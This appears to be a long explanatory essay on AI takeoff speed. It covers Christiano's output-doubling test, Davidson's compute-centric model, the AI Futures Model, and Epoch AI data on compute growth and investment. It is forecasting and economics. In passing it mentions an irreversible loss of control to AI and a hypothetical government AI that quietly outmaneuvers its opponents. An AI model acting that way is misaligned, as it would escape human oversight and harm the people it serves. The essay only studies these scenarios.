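Byrnes finds that scenario much more likely. In the essay Greenblatt was answering, he guessed that one consumer gaming processor would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch, once researchers understand the algorithm that the brain's cortex uses. He expects people who experiment with small models and publish their results to work out that algorithm. He concedes that very profitable technologies seldom arrive in sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made years earlier, but he offers wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain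 reactions as exceptions. Reasoning models are weak evidence against his view, since they are language models and he expects AGI to be something else. They don't support it either, because they came from a cheap idea applied to a model that was expensive to train, and he expects the next breakthrough not to need such a model.

A takeoff could also be fast without any neglected method, even if spending and compute stayed exactly on trend. In the same comment, Greenblatt estimated that each tenfold increase in effective compute currently raises a language model's performance by about one standard deviation of human ability. At 20-fold growth a year, it would take three years to go from the level of a typical person to four standard deviations above, a level reached by about one person in 30,000. He thought it plausible but unlikely that each tenfold increase will instead bring four to six standard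 deviations once AI reaches human level. The same gain would then take six to nine months even if research did not accelerate, and he suggested that AI might pass through the human range in months or even weeks. He discusses the returns to scaling beyond top human level in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Greenblatt, 2025).

### Short timelines against the output test

The second argument is that timelines under ten years are in tension with gradual takeoff as Christiano defined it. It appears in a 2021 comment on the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, probably by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, the commenter reasoned, the world economy should be doubling in 2029, should already have doubled over 2025–2028, and should probably have begun to accelerate by 2021. He saw no sign of acceleration. He thought Christiano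 and Cotra mostly responded to the tension by doubting short timelines, whereas he mostly doubted gradual takeoff.

Five years later, there is less time for a four-year doubling of world output to finish before the first one-year doubling begins. The table assumes that output grows 3% a year through 2026 and shows how fast it would then have to grow to meet that condition.

| First one-year doubling begins | Latest possible four-year doubling | Growth needed each year from 2027 |
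|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 2024–2027 | 83% |
| January 2029 | 2025–2028 | 37% |
| January 2030 | 2026–2029 | 25% |
| January 2031 | 2027–2030 | 19% |

An early doubling would therefore almost certainly be a fast takeoff by this test. How much this raises a forecaster's probability of a fast takeoff depends on their timeline. Suppose two forecasters both give even odds to fast and gradual takeoff, whatever the date, but one gives 80% to a one-year doubling that begins by January 2029 and the other gives 20%. Ordinary growth through 2026 all but rules out an early, gradual takeoff, so the first forecaster's probability of a fast takeoff rises to 83% and the second's to only 56%. Their probabilities of an early doubling should also fall, to 67% and 11% respectively. Kokotajlo's disagreement with Christiano and Cotra had this form, since they revised different beliefs in response to the same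 ordinary growth.

Christiano's test depends on when output doubles, not on when human-level AI arrives, which offers one way to resolve the tension. If human-level AI appears in 2028 but factories, robots and power plants take years to build, output could double over 2029–2032 before it first doubles in a single year. The takeoff would then count as gradual, even though the AI had arrived in an ordinary economy, without the years of visible upheaval that gradualists expected to come first.

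### Why Christiano raised his estimate

Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50% because he thought AI output was already growing faster than threefold a year, the rate that marks the boundary in his toy model. But he also gave perhaps a 30% chance that one kind of complementarity between people and AI, in which AI handles short tasks and people handle long ones, would be enough by itself to make takeoff clearly gradual. Another commenter thought complementarity would be too small in practice to matter.

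Christiano thought the biggest open question was how much revenue AI would generate before it transforms the economy. If yearly revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars first, a gradual takeoff is very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff is gradual depends heavily on how highly people value speculative investments in AI. He found the higher figure easy to imagine because he then thought transformative AI would most likely come in the 2030s, which left five to ten years for revenue to grow.

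His timeline has since shortened, which leaves less time for revenue to grow. If revenue tripled every year from $175 billion in mid-2026, it would reach about $0.9 trillion by January 2028, between his two cases, and pass $10 trillion in early 2030. Revenue has beaten his 2023 forecast tenfold, but it could still be too small to make takeoff gradual if the transition comes early enough.

Christiano's estimate also depends partly on how output is measured. Much of AI's most important work may be research on AI itself, which national accounts could value at far less than it is worth. Christiano imagined alien accountants assessing the present value of everything on Earth. He thought a fast takeoff was fairly unlikely by their measure. The same events might count as fast by other reasonable measures of output.

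### What AI has done to output so far

AI investment has become large enough to show up in national accounts, but its effect on the size of the economy is still small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimates that spending on data centers and their equipment has reached about 2.5% of US output, or $840 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, the amount above the 2015–2022 trend was 1.3% of output. Furman ran the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without this extra spending and found that it had raised output by only about 0.3%. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brought the total to 0.6%.

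Most of the gap between 1.3% and 0.3% comes from imports. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending, including about 90% of what was spent on computers, went on imports, which add nothing to US output. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found a similar pattern in the official accounts for the third quarter. Revisions raised both AI-related investment and AI-related imports, and their effects on growth largely offset each other. Higher interest rates also discourage other investment, such as housing.

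This corrects an impression left by one of Furman's earlier figures. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported his calculation that US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been nearly zero without investment in information-processing technology. Furman subtracted that investment from the total, but he did not estimate how the economy would have grown without the boom, when it would have imported fewer chips and probably had lower interest rates.

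Furman's *What If?* cautions that the Fed's model tends to show small responses, partly because its assumptions come from calmer times. A larger problem for the takeoff debate is that Christiano's test concerns the whole world, where one country's imports are another's output. But the effect cannot be very large there either, because AI investment approaching 1% of world output can have directly raised that output by at most about 1%, and by less where it displaced something else. If all AI investment kept growing at 70% a year, the rate the largest cloud companies had reached, it would take about six years before the yearly increase alone could lift world growth from 3% to 19%. By then, AI investment would be more than a fifth of world output.

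Using AI could raise output sooner than building data centers does, but economists have found little sign of this so far. Furman calls the evidence of higher productivity "debatable and not large" and leaves it out of his estimate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the recent pickup in US productivity mostly began before generative AI spread, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, though they expect large effects later. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of productivity that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. That measure grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%.

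*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that US output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. Both rates are ordinary for a rich country and well below the 19% a year needed for output to double in four years.

### Which takeoff the spending bears on

In a 2025 online exchange, two people drew different conclusions from this combination of striking AI and ordinary growth. One argued that takeoff in Christiano's sense had not begun, so nobody had yet had much chance to see whether it would be gradual. The other replied that it had begun, because existing systems, though not AGI, did things that most people once thought would require AGI and were already speeding up programming and mathematics. The first answered that Christiano had predicted a world transformed before the most powerful systems arrive, with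 growth of perhaps 50% a year, and that the world was plainly not like that. The first person therefore concluded that if takeoff had begun, or if powerful AI was only a few years away, the takeoff was the kind Christiano would call fast.

That reply is correct about the output test, but many people who care about takeoff speed care about something other than output. Kokotajlo has argued that what matters is the state of the world shortly before AI causes an irreversible loss of control. This includes whether smaller failures have served as warnings, whether the leading systems are varied and held by several groups, whether people are alarmed, and whether the world is already strange. Output data could fail to reflect any of this. He notes that European powers controlled the oceans and most of the Americas by 1700, long before world growth picked up around 1850.

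He describes two futures in which the measures give different results. In one, profitable AI alarms everyone for years and many groups compete, but businesses adopt it so slowly that world growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period near 30%. That takeoff is fast by the output test but gradual in the ways he cares about. In the other, a government gathers the country's computers and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It quietly outmaneuvers its opponents. Because the AI is so expensive, economic growth then rises in stages, with output doubling over four years before it doubles in one.

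The spending record bears most directly on whether powerful AI will arrive in a world where it is already a major industry, with large investors and several well-equipped competitors. Gradualists predicted that world, and it largely exists. The record is weaker evidence about jumps in capability, since the pace of progress more than doubled in 2024 with no matching change in the growth of training runs. It hardly bears on the output test (a four-year doubling of output before a one-year doubling) until investment or AI's products become a much larger share of the economy. Someone who raises their probability of gradual takeoff from 50% to 77% because of AI revenue should therefore not give 77% to the four-year doubling coming first. If they also expect the transition within two or three years, their probability that the four-year doubling comes first should have fallen.

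## How compute growth enters models of takeoff speed

Christiano's test measures takeoff by world output, so its result depends on how quickly people adopt AI and build factories as well as on how quickly AI improves. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funding organization Open Philanthropy, tried to isolate AI's improvement in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. He built a model in which AI becomes more capable as developers spend more, chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. A forecaster can use the model to calculate how much shorter takeoff would be if any one of these trends sped up.

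### A gap and a speed

Davidson defines takeoff as the period from when AI can readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it can readily do all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable and that an organization could make the necessary changes within a year, whether or not any has done so. AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, because output is about $100 trillion, workers receive about half of it, and AI could do a fifth of their work. The generative AI industry's yearly revenue of about $175 billion equals the pay for roughly a third of 1% of human work, though existing AI could probably do more work than customers currently buy.

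The model ranks AI systems by effective compute, measured against the algorithms of 2020. If an algorithm needs half as many operations as its 2020 equivalent, each operation counts as two. For the largest training run,

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add when each is in orders of magnitude a year. The gap is the number of orders of magnitude in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do 100%. Then

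takeoff length = gap / (growth from spending + growth from cheaper compute + growth from algorithms)

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give rough growth rates for the period when AI crosses the effective compute gap. Each year, spending doubles (0.3 orders of magnitude), compute per dollar rises 1.6-fold (0.2) and algorithms become 6.3 times as efficient (0.8). Together these raise effective compute by 1.3 orders of magnitude, or 20-fold, each year. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, takeoff lasts 4/1.3, or about three years.

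In this calculation, AI goes from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it within four years, without any sudden jump. Davidson's slides also include an aggressive case, in which the gap is one order of magnitude, the speed is two orders a year, and takeoff lasts six months. In the conservative case, the gap is eight orders of magnitude, the speed is half an order a year, and takeoff lasts 16 years.

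### Where the gap comes from

Nobody has built either system, so Davidson estimated the gap from analogies. One analogy was the spread in difficulty between language tests. In an extrapolation from early GPT models, the first test AI mastered needed four to five orders of magnitude less training compute than the last. He lowered this to three because newer models gain more from each extra operation, then added two because real work varies more than language tests.

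Other analogies gave smaller estimates of the gap. Among people, a 10% larger brain is associated with about 4.5 more IQ points. If AI models gained as much from size, a model ten times as large would gain about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. Training it would take about a hundred times the compute, because it would also need ten times the data, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. Davidson also noted that companies find it hard to automate a fifth of a job without reorganizing the rest. If AI improves too fast for them to reorganize, it may become useful for partial and complete automation at nearly the same time, which also implies a small gap.

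He settled on a gap of about four orders of magnitude, but would not have been surprised by one or eight. The estimate also depends on how much compute full automation requires, for which his median was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If 10^30 were enough, he would put the gap at two to three orders of magnitude, because existing AI would already be much closer to full automation.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer rated the evidence for the gap among the report's most serious weaknesses. The reviewer argues that the brain comparisons give only lower limits, because some tasks are far easier for AI than others and people's abilities vary in different ways, so Davidson should have taken the highest of these limits instead of averaging them with the rest. Some of the differences might also add up. If the hardest language task needs four orders of magnitude more compute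 than the easiest, and learning by trial and error adds another four, the full gap could be eight orders of magnitude.

Davidson had conceded that most of the evidence for a small gap ignores AI's uneven abilities. The reviewer is right about the averaging, but the difficulty of partly automating jobs is a reason to expect a smaller gap, so four orders of magnitude is not clearly too low. The range of one to eight orders is easier to defend than any single number within it.

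The reviewer nevertheless thought there was a good chance that takeoff would be much faster than Davidson forecast, because new techniques, such as having a model write out its reasoning, might suddenly bring AI to the endpoint. Reasoning models have since arrived. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they were worth a tenfold increase in compute, which would cover one of Davidson's four orders of magnitude.

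### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows how the three-year result changes if one input is half or twice Davidson's rough value and the others stay fixed.

| Input | Rough value | Takeoff if halved | Takeoff if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 4 orders | 1.5 years | 6.2 years |
| Growth from spending | 0.3 orders a year | 3.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Growth from cheaper compute | 0.2 orders a year | 3.3 years | 2.7 years |
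| Growth from algorithms | 0.8 orders a year | 4.4 years | 1.9 years |

The gap has the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by algorithms. Spending accounts for less than a quarter of the speed. If spending grows twice as fast as Davidson assumed, measured in orders of magnitude, the expected takeoff is only about seven months shorter.

Spending matters much more if the gap is small, because a developer can enlarge a training run quickly by using a larger share of the chips that already exist. Davidson thought the largest run could use at most about 10% of the computation the world's chips can do in a year, for example by using 30% of them for four months. In 2022 the largest public run was three to four orders of magnitude below that ceiling. He imagined one company or government buying most of a year's output from Nvidia or TSMC and training a model with a hundred times as much compute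 as the previous record. If the gap were two orders of magnitude, that purchase could close most or all of it.

Large investments before takeoff make this less likely, since they leave less room for growth later. Altman similarly argued that short timelines favor a slower takeoff. Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of how much room remains. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI had about 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 20–30% of the world's working AI compute, so the total was 12–18 million. Over a year, that total supplies 100–160 billion H100-hours. Grok 4, the largest training run with a public estimate, used 246 million, or about 0.2%. A run could therefore be about 50 times as large (1.7 orders of magnitude) before reaching Davidson's ceiling, unless a developer has already trained something much larger in secret.

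Davidson also assumed that governments and large companies would eventually "wake up" to AI's value and invest as fast as chipmakers could expand. He guessed, based on wartime munitions production, TSMC's growth and the time needed to build a chip factory, that the world's chip supply would then grow by about 25% a year, and he would have been surprised by growth above roughly 50%. The largest cloud companies have been raising AI capital expenditure by about 70% a year. Some of that growth comes from factories switching from other kinds of chips to AI chips, which cannot continue indefinitely, but investment has so far grown faster than he expected.

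### How automation speeds up research

The rate for algorithms is so high because Davidson expected AI to do a growing share of the research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains the mechanism using three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labor and AI labor. In every time step, the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. AI and people then produce goods and do research, and the research makes chips cheaper and algorithms better. The economy reinvests some of its output, and the next training run is larger and more efficient.

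The link between research and progress is

growth in efficiency = r × growth in cumulative research

where cumulative research is all the research done so far, and r is the number of times efficiency doubles when that total doubles. Between 2006 and 2022, cumulative semiconductor research grew about 5.4% a year and the performance per dollar of graphics chips grew 28%, so r was 5.2. For software, Davidson used 1.25. Because the total includes decades of past work, a sudden rise in chip research takes more than ten years to have its full effect on progress, too late to matter much in a three-year takeoff.

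AI labor increases the amount of research. If AI does 20% of the tasks, researchers can concentrate on the other 80%, which then get 1.25 times as much labor (100/80). In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that research speeds up by a factor of about 1.3 when AI does 20% of the tasks and about 1.8 when it does 40%. He expects AI research to be easier to automate than the wider economy, so the higher figure may apply as soon as takeoff begins. In his simulations, automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

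A simplified calculation shows how the loop works. Suppose spending and cheaper chips add a steady 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and human researchers without AI would add 0.4 through better algorithms. AI's share of research tasks, a, rises evenly from 20% to 100% across a gap of four orders of magnitude, and algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − a). Crossing the gap then takes 2.5 years, compared with 4.4 without the speed-up. The first two orders take 1.7 years and the last two less than 0.8. This exaggerates the acceleration because it leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, but it shows how timing the first half of the gap could lead someone to badly overestimate the second.

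The full model's median takeoff is 3.6 years across simulations with randomly chosen inputs. Davidson's own probabilities, which allow for factors the model omits, were 25% for a takeoff of less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten.

According to Davidson's slides, the median doubling time of world output in the same simulations is 8.4 years at five years before full automation, 2.4 years at two years before and 0.7 years at one year before. Interpolating between these figures gives output growth of roughly 80% in the four years before the first one-year doubling. The takeoff is therefore narrowly fast by Christiano's test, even though the model assumes that people deploy AI as soon as it exists.

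The evidence for the estimates of r, the returns to research, is weak. Davidson's estimates of r for hardware range from 4.3 to 7.1, depending on the period. For software, he compared efficiency gains on a few tasks, mainly image recognition, with estimates of how many people were writing AI papers. Research effort and progress have also grown together for decades, so it is hard to tell how much one causes the other. When a commenter questioned this family of growth models, Davidson replied that extrapolating past progress would be worse, because it ignores what happens when research effort suddenly rises. That is a good reason to include r, but the estimate of 1.25 is still uncertain, and Davidson gave r a wide range in the simulations.

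The reviewer doubted that gains from hardware and algorithms simply multiply. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has an advantage over the older LSTM that grows with the amount of compute. The reviewer calculated that this advantage would be about 150 times as large at 10^36 FLOP as at 10^24. If later advances behave the same way, the model underestimates how much the largest training runs will benefit from better algorithms.

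### From 2040 to 2030

In the original model, AI becomes able to do all economic tasks around 2040 with Davidson's preferred inputs. The median date across the random simulations is 2045. An update in early 2025 made two main changes and moved the date to about 2030.

The first change raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year, which the original settings implied, to about 12-fold. The new rate multiplies Epoch AI's measurements of annual growth, which were four- to fivefold for training compute and threefold for algorithms. AI then crosses any given gap 2.7 times as fast, because the time needed depends on orders of magnitude, and growth rises from 0.4 to 1.08 orders of magnitude a year. The update described this as scaling "5 times faster" because 12 is about five times 2.5.

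The second change lowered the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The update estimated that AI systems of late 2024 used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute and could do 2.5% of AI research tasks. The 2.5% estimate was based partly on the best systems doing as well on a set of research problems as human researchers given about four hours. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes an increase in effective compute of about six orders of magnitude, so going from 2.5% to 100% takes a little over five.

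The two changes affect arrival date and takeoff length differently. The calculations in the table start from 10^27 FLOP in late 2024, with growth held constant and the gap between 20% and 100% held at four orders of magnitude. The last column gives the dates from the full model, which includes the feedback loop.

| Yearly growth | Needed for full automation | Years to full automation | Years from 20% to 100% | Date in the full model |
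|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 10^36 | 22.6 | 10.0 | 2040 |
| 12-fold | 10^36 | 8.3 | 3.7 | late 2034 |
| 2.5-fold | 2 × 10^32 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 2032 |
| 12-fold | 2 × 10^32 | 4.9 | 3.7 | late 2028 |

Faster growth shortens both periods. A lower requirement brings the 20% and 100% milestones forward by the same amount, so without feedback it does not change the time between them. In the full model, the original inputs already gave a takeoff of about four years, because automation and extra investment sped up the move from 20% to 100%. The update shortened takeoff to two or three years and brought full automation forward by about a decade. The update's headline date for full automation, about 2030, is a mean. Its central scenario has full automation in 2027 or 2028, its aggressive one in 2026 and its conservative one in 2035.

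The evidence is much better for the first change than for the second. Epoch AI measured the growth in training compute, whereas the 2.5% figure is an informed guess, and the update gives 1% to 10% as a reasonable range. The AI Futures Project reports in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that the model's medians fall in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

A smaller compute gap between 20% and full automation can shorten takeoff but delay full automation. This happens when the requirement for full automation stays fixed, because AI then reaches 20% automation later and has less time to speed up research. Davidson found that shortening takeoff by two years in this way delays full automation by about three years. A forecaster who changes an arrival date because of new spending data therefore has to identify which input changed before drawing any conclusion about takeoff.

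### What a share of tasks leaves out

Davidson's model reduces AI's abilities to one number, the percentage of tasks it can do. But AI could reach 20% by simple methods and then stay far from 100% for a long time. In Davidson's own historical example, machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, by methods that were far from able to automate the rest. He replies that a model needs some scale running from today's AI to AI that can do everything, and that he knew of no better one.

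The percentage alone also doesn't determine how much faster research goes. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that the effect depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks slow the work. Suppose researchers do tasks one after another, and AI does its share ten times as fast as people. If the share is half, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast, and an AI a thousand times as fast as people would raise that only to 2. If the share is 90%, the project goes 5.3 times as fast with the slower AI and almost 10 times as fast with the faster one. Making AI faster therefore has little effect until it can do most of the work. Davidson's production functions include such bottlenecks, but he had to assume how strong they are.

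Time lags are another problem. The reviewer pointed out that progress can accelerate without limit only if the delay between inventing an improvement and using it shrinks toward zero. If every new algorithm takes at least a month to put into use, that month limits how fast the loop can run. Davidson treated slow deployment as equivalent to a smaller gap, which may give the right length for takeoff but the wrong course of events.

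Investment raises a similar issue, since Davidson specified its growth rate rather than deriving it from what investors stood to gain. Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (2025), adds costs for expanding computing capacity and other capital quickly, so the economy can't turn money into data centers immediately. With its median inputs, it predicts AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project.

### Coding, research taste and experiments

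The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, replaces the general share of tasks with two skills that matter for AI research, coding and research taste. Research taste is the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from the results. In the model, developers use compute to train AI models, run experiments and run the AI systems that do the research.

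The model has three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** The first stage ends with an "automated coder", able to replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The original version extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the testing organization METR, and linked it to effective compute.
2. **Automating research taste.** AI coders implement experiments faster, but the company still has limited compute for running them. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all AI research.
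3. **The intelligence explosion.** AI researchers improve their successors. The stage can lead to superintelligence, which the model defines by a gap: the AI is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The third stage depends most on a condition the project calls a taste-only singularity. As AI's research taste improves, it learns more from each experiment. But ideas become harder to find, so each further improvement takes more research. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh that difficulty, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes less time than the one before, even without more compute or better coding.

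Let b be the length of each doubling divided by the length of the previous one. If the first doubling takes a year, an unlimited number of doublings would take only 3.3 years with a b of 0.7, while the first ten would take 26 years with a b of 1.2. With the inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, the median b is 1.2. But b is below 1 in 38% of simulations, and in 17% it is 0.7 or lower. The group had used 0.7 for *AI 2027*, its earlier scenario of a very fast takeoff.

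Most simulations therefore have no taste-only singularity, but many still reach superintelligence because compute keeps growing. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows an automated coder within one year and a 43% chance within three. The median simulation takes about five years. Lifland's own probabilities are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and manufacturing chips. His median is two years and Kokotajlo's is one and a half. Davidson's three years measure a different period, which starts at 20% automation and ends before superintelligence.

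Early arrival is correlated with fast takeoff in this model. Among simulations that produce a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a b below 0.7, twice the overall share. Inputs that make AI more useful for research tend to speed up progress before and after a superhuman coder arrives. Kokotajlo is not sure the correlation is real. He suspects takeoff might be extremely fast if AI arrives late, because companies would have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then.

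A 2026 revision of the model added two alternatives to task length for predicting when the automated coder will arrive. These are AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, and that the gain above their unaided speed was doubling every five months. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19, making programmers 20 times as fast, in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. His estimate of the current speed-up draws partly on a survey of Anthropic's own staff, who may overrate the help they get.

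The same revision began to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly. A discovery improves the company's AI only after a new model has been trained with it, which takes time and compute. This step made very fast takeoffs less likely, similar to what the reviewer of Davidson's model had argued about delays. But Lifland also raised two other inputs because of evidence that AI's research taste was improving faster than expected, and those changes make very fast takeoffs more likely.

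Many of the model's 33 parameters are guesses, but a far simpler model gives a broadly similar picture of where current trends lead. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters and extends current growth rates in compute and algorithmic efficiency. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, and in most simulations research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035. These simulations include neither full automation of coding nor superhuman research taste, which produce the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model.

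## What a slowdown in compute growth would show

All of these takeoff models depend on continued growth in compute, which cannot keep its current pace for many more years unless the economy changes dramatically. The training compute of the largest language models has risen about fivefold a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen only 2.5-fold. If compute growth slows before AI transforms the economy, forecasters will learn how much of AI's progress depended on that growth. This matters for takeoff speed because a takeoff that needs ever more chips is limited by how fast people can pay for and build them.

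### Why present growth is hard to sustain

Leading labs' compute has grown faster than chip production because the labs have taken a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, which is closer to recent growth in chip sales, they reach 80% in about three years.

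OpenAI's plans already imply some slowing. The power capacity of its data centers roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts, and the company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since the end of 2025. Compute will grow somewhat faster than power, because newer chips do more work per watt.

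Once the leading labs run out of other companies' chips to take over, keeping up their compute growth becomes very expensive. Chips improve about 1.5-fold a year in performance per dollar, so quadrupling the output of computing power every year would require capital expenditure to grow about 2.7-fold a year. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of current world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the whole economy.

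If investment stopped growing, compute would still grow for years. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the year-end stock had been added that year. If yearly spending had then stayed flat while chips kept improving, the stock would have doubled in 2026 and grown about 1.7-fold in 2027, ignoring any chips that companies retired.

Developers will also soon reach the limit of about nine months beyond which longer training runs stop paying. The exact limit depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve. If together they improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that has to finish on a given date achieves an effective compute proportional to

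L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. That makes g equal to ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4 a year, so the longest worthwhile run lasts 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the trend since 2020, runs reach that length in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, fivefold growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster. Faster algorithmic progress would lower the limit further. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, runs longer than about six months would not pay.

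A lab can keep enlarging its biggest training run after growth in its total compute slows, by taking chips away from experiments. Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so there is room to do this. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that labs could sustain fivefold annual growth this way for another one to two years. A slowdown may therefore show up later in the size of the largest run than in most other figures.

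### Longer waits and nervous investors

The more computing power a lab wants, the longer it has to wait for it. Epoch AI estimated the lead time, from planning a new AI project to deploying the model, at different levels of investment.

| Main constraint | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | close to zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
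| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Longer lead times slow investment because investors usually want to see what one system earns before they pay for a much larger one. In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI adjusts for the longer lead times and puts it at about 2035. If each 2.2-fold increase is one round of investment, every round takes about four months longer than the one before. These delays add up, so the five or so rounds between $15 billion and $1 trillion take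 about nine years instead of five.

These lead times are rough estimates. In the same article, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase adds eight months to the wait, but says it could add as little as four. xAI built the first Colossus data center in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes about two years. Spending has not slowed yet. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year, above the 2.2-fold that Epoch AI had started from.

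A shortage of financing could slow compute growth before limits on construction do. Epoch AI notes that capital expenditure, at close to $1 trillion a year, already takes most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies, so further growth will depend increasingly on outside money. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. In early November 2026, technology shares had their worst day in a year, and Reuters (November 2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, reported that investors were worried about financing and returns on AI spending. Anthropic's shares later dipped below their initial public offering price of $83, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, but were back above $98 by the end of the month. Lower share prices make it more expensive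 for companies to raise money for more chips.

### How to read a slowdown

If AI progress slows along with compute growth, compute was the main driver, and takeoff will take at least as long as building the necessary power plants, data centers and chip factories. A sudden takeoff on a fixed stock of chips would become much less likely. If progress continues at its old pace or speeds up, better software can sustain it without matching growth in spending. A fast takeoff could then begin while investment was flat, and a forecaster who watched only investment would have no warning.

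What a slowdown shows about takeoff speed also depends on its cause. If chip factories cannot expand quickly enough, compute growth will fall whichever view of takeoff is right, so the fall is little evidence for either. If investors withdraw because customers find AI less useful than expected, AI's economic impact will probably stop growing too, whereas gradualists expect it to keep growing before the most powerful systems arrive. If funding fell, labs would probably also hire fewer researchers, and nobody could tell whether the shortage of compute or of researchers had slowed them down.

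### A model that ties progress to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how AI would progress if compute were the only input that mattered. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

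In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve because developers use compute for experiments, though ideas may get harder to find as the field advances. After a short adjustment period,

growth of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

where λ is the return to extra experiments and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If experiments and training each keep a constant share of research compute, then

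growth of time horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

where e is the percentage rise in the time horizon from a 1% rise in training compute. Whitfill and colleagues argue that e must be constant, because both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates for years. If compute growth halves, growth of the time horizon therefore halves as well. With their values of 0.454 for e and 0.95 for λ/β, a tenfold increase in research compute lengthens the time horizon almost eightfold.

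The model includes no researchers, human or AI, so it rules out by assumption a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable, and they offer the model only for the period before any such acceleration begins. The result is therefore not evidence against a software-only singularity.

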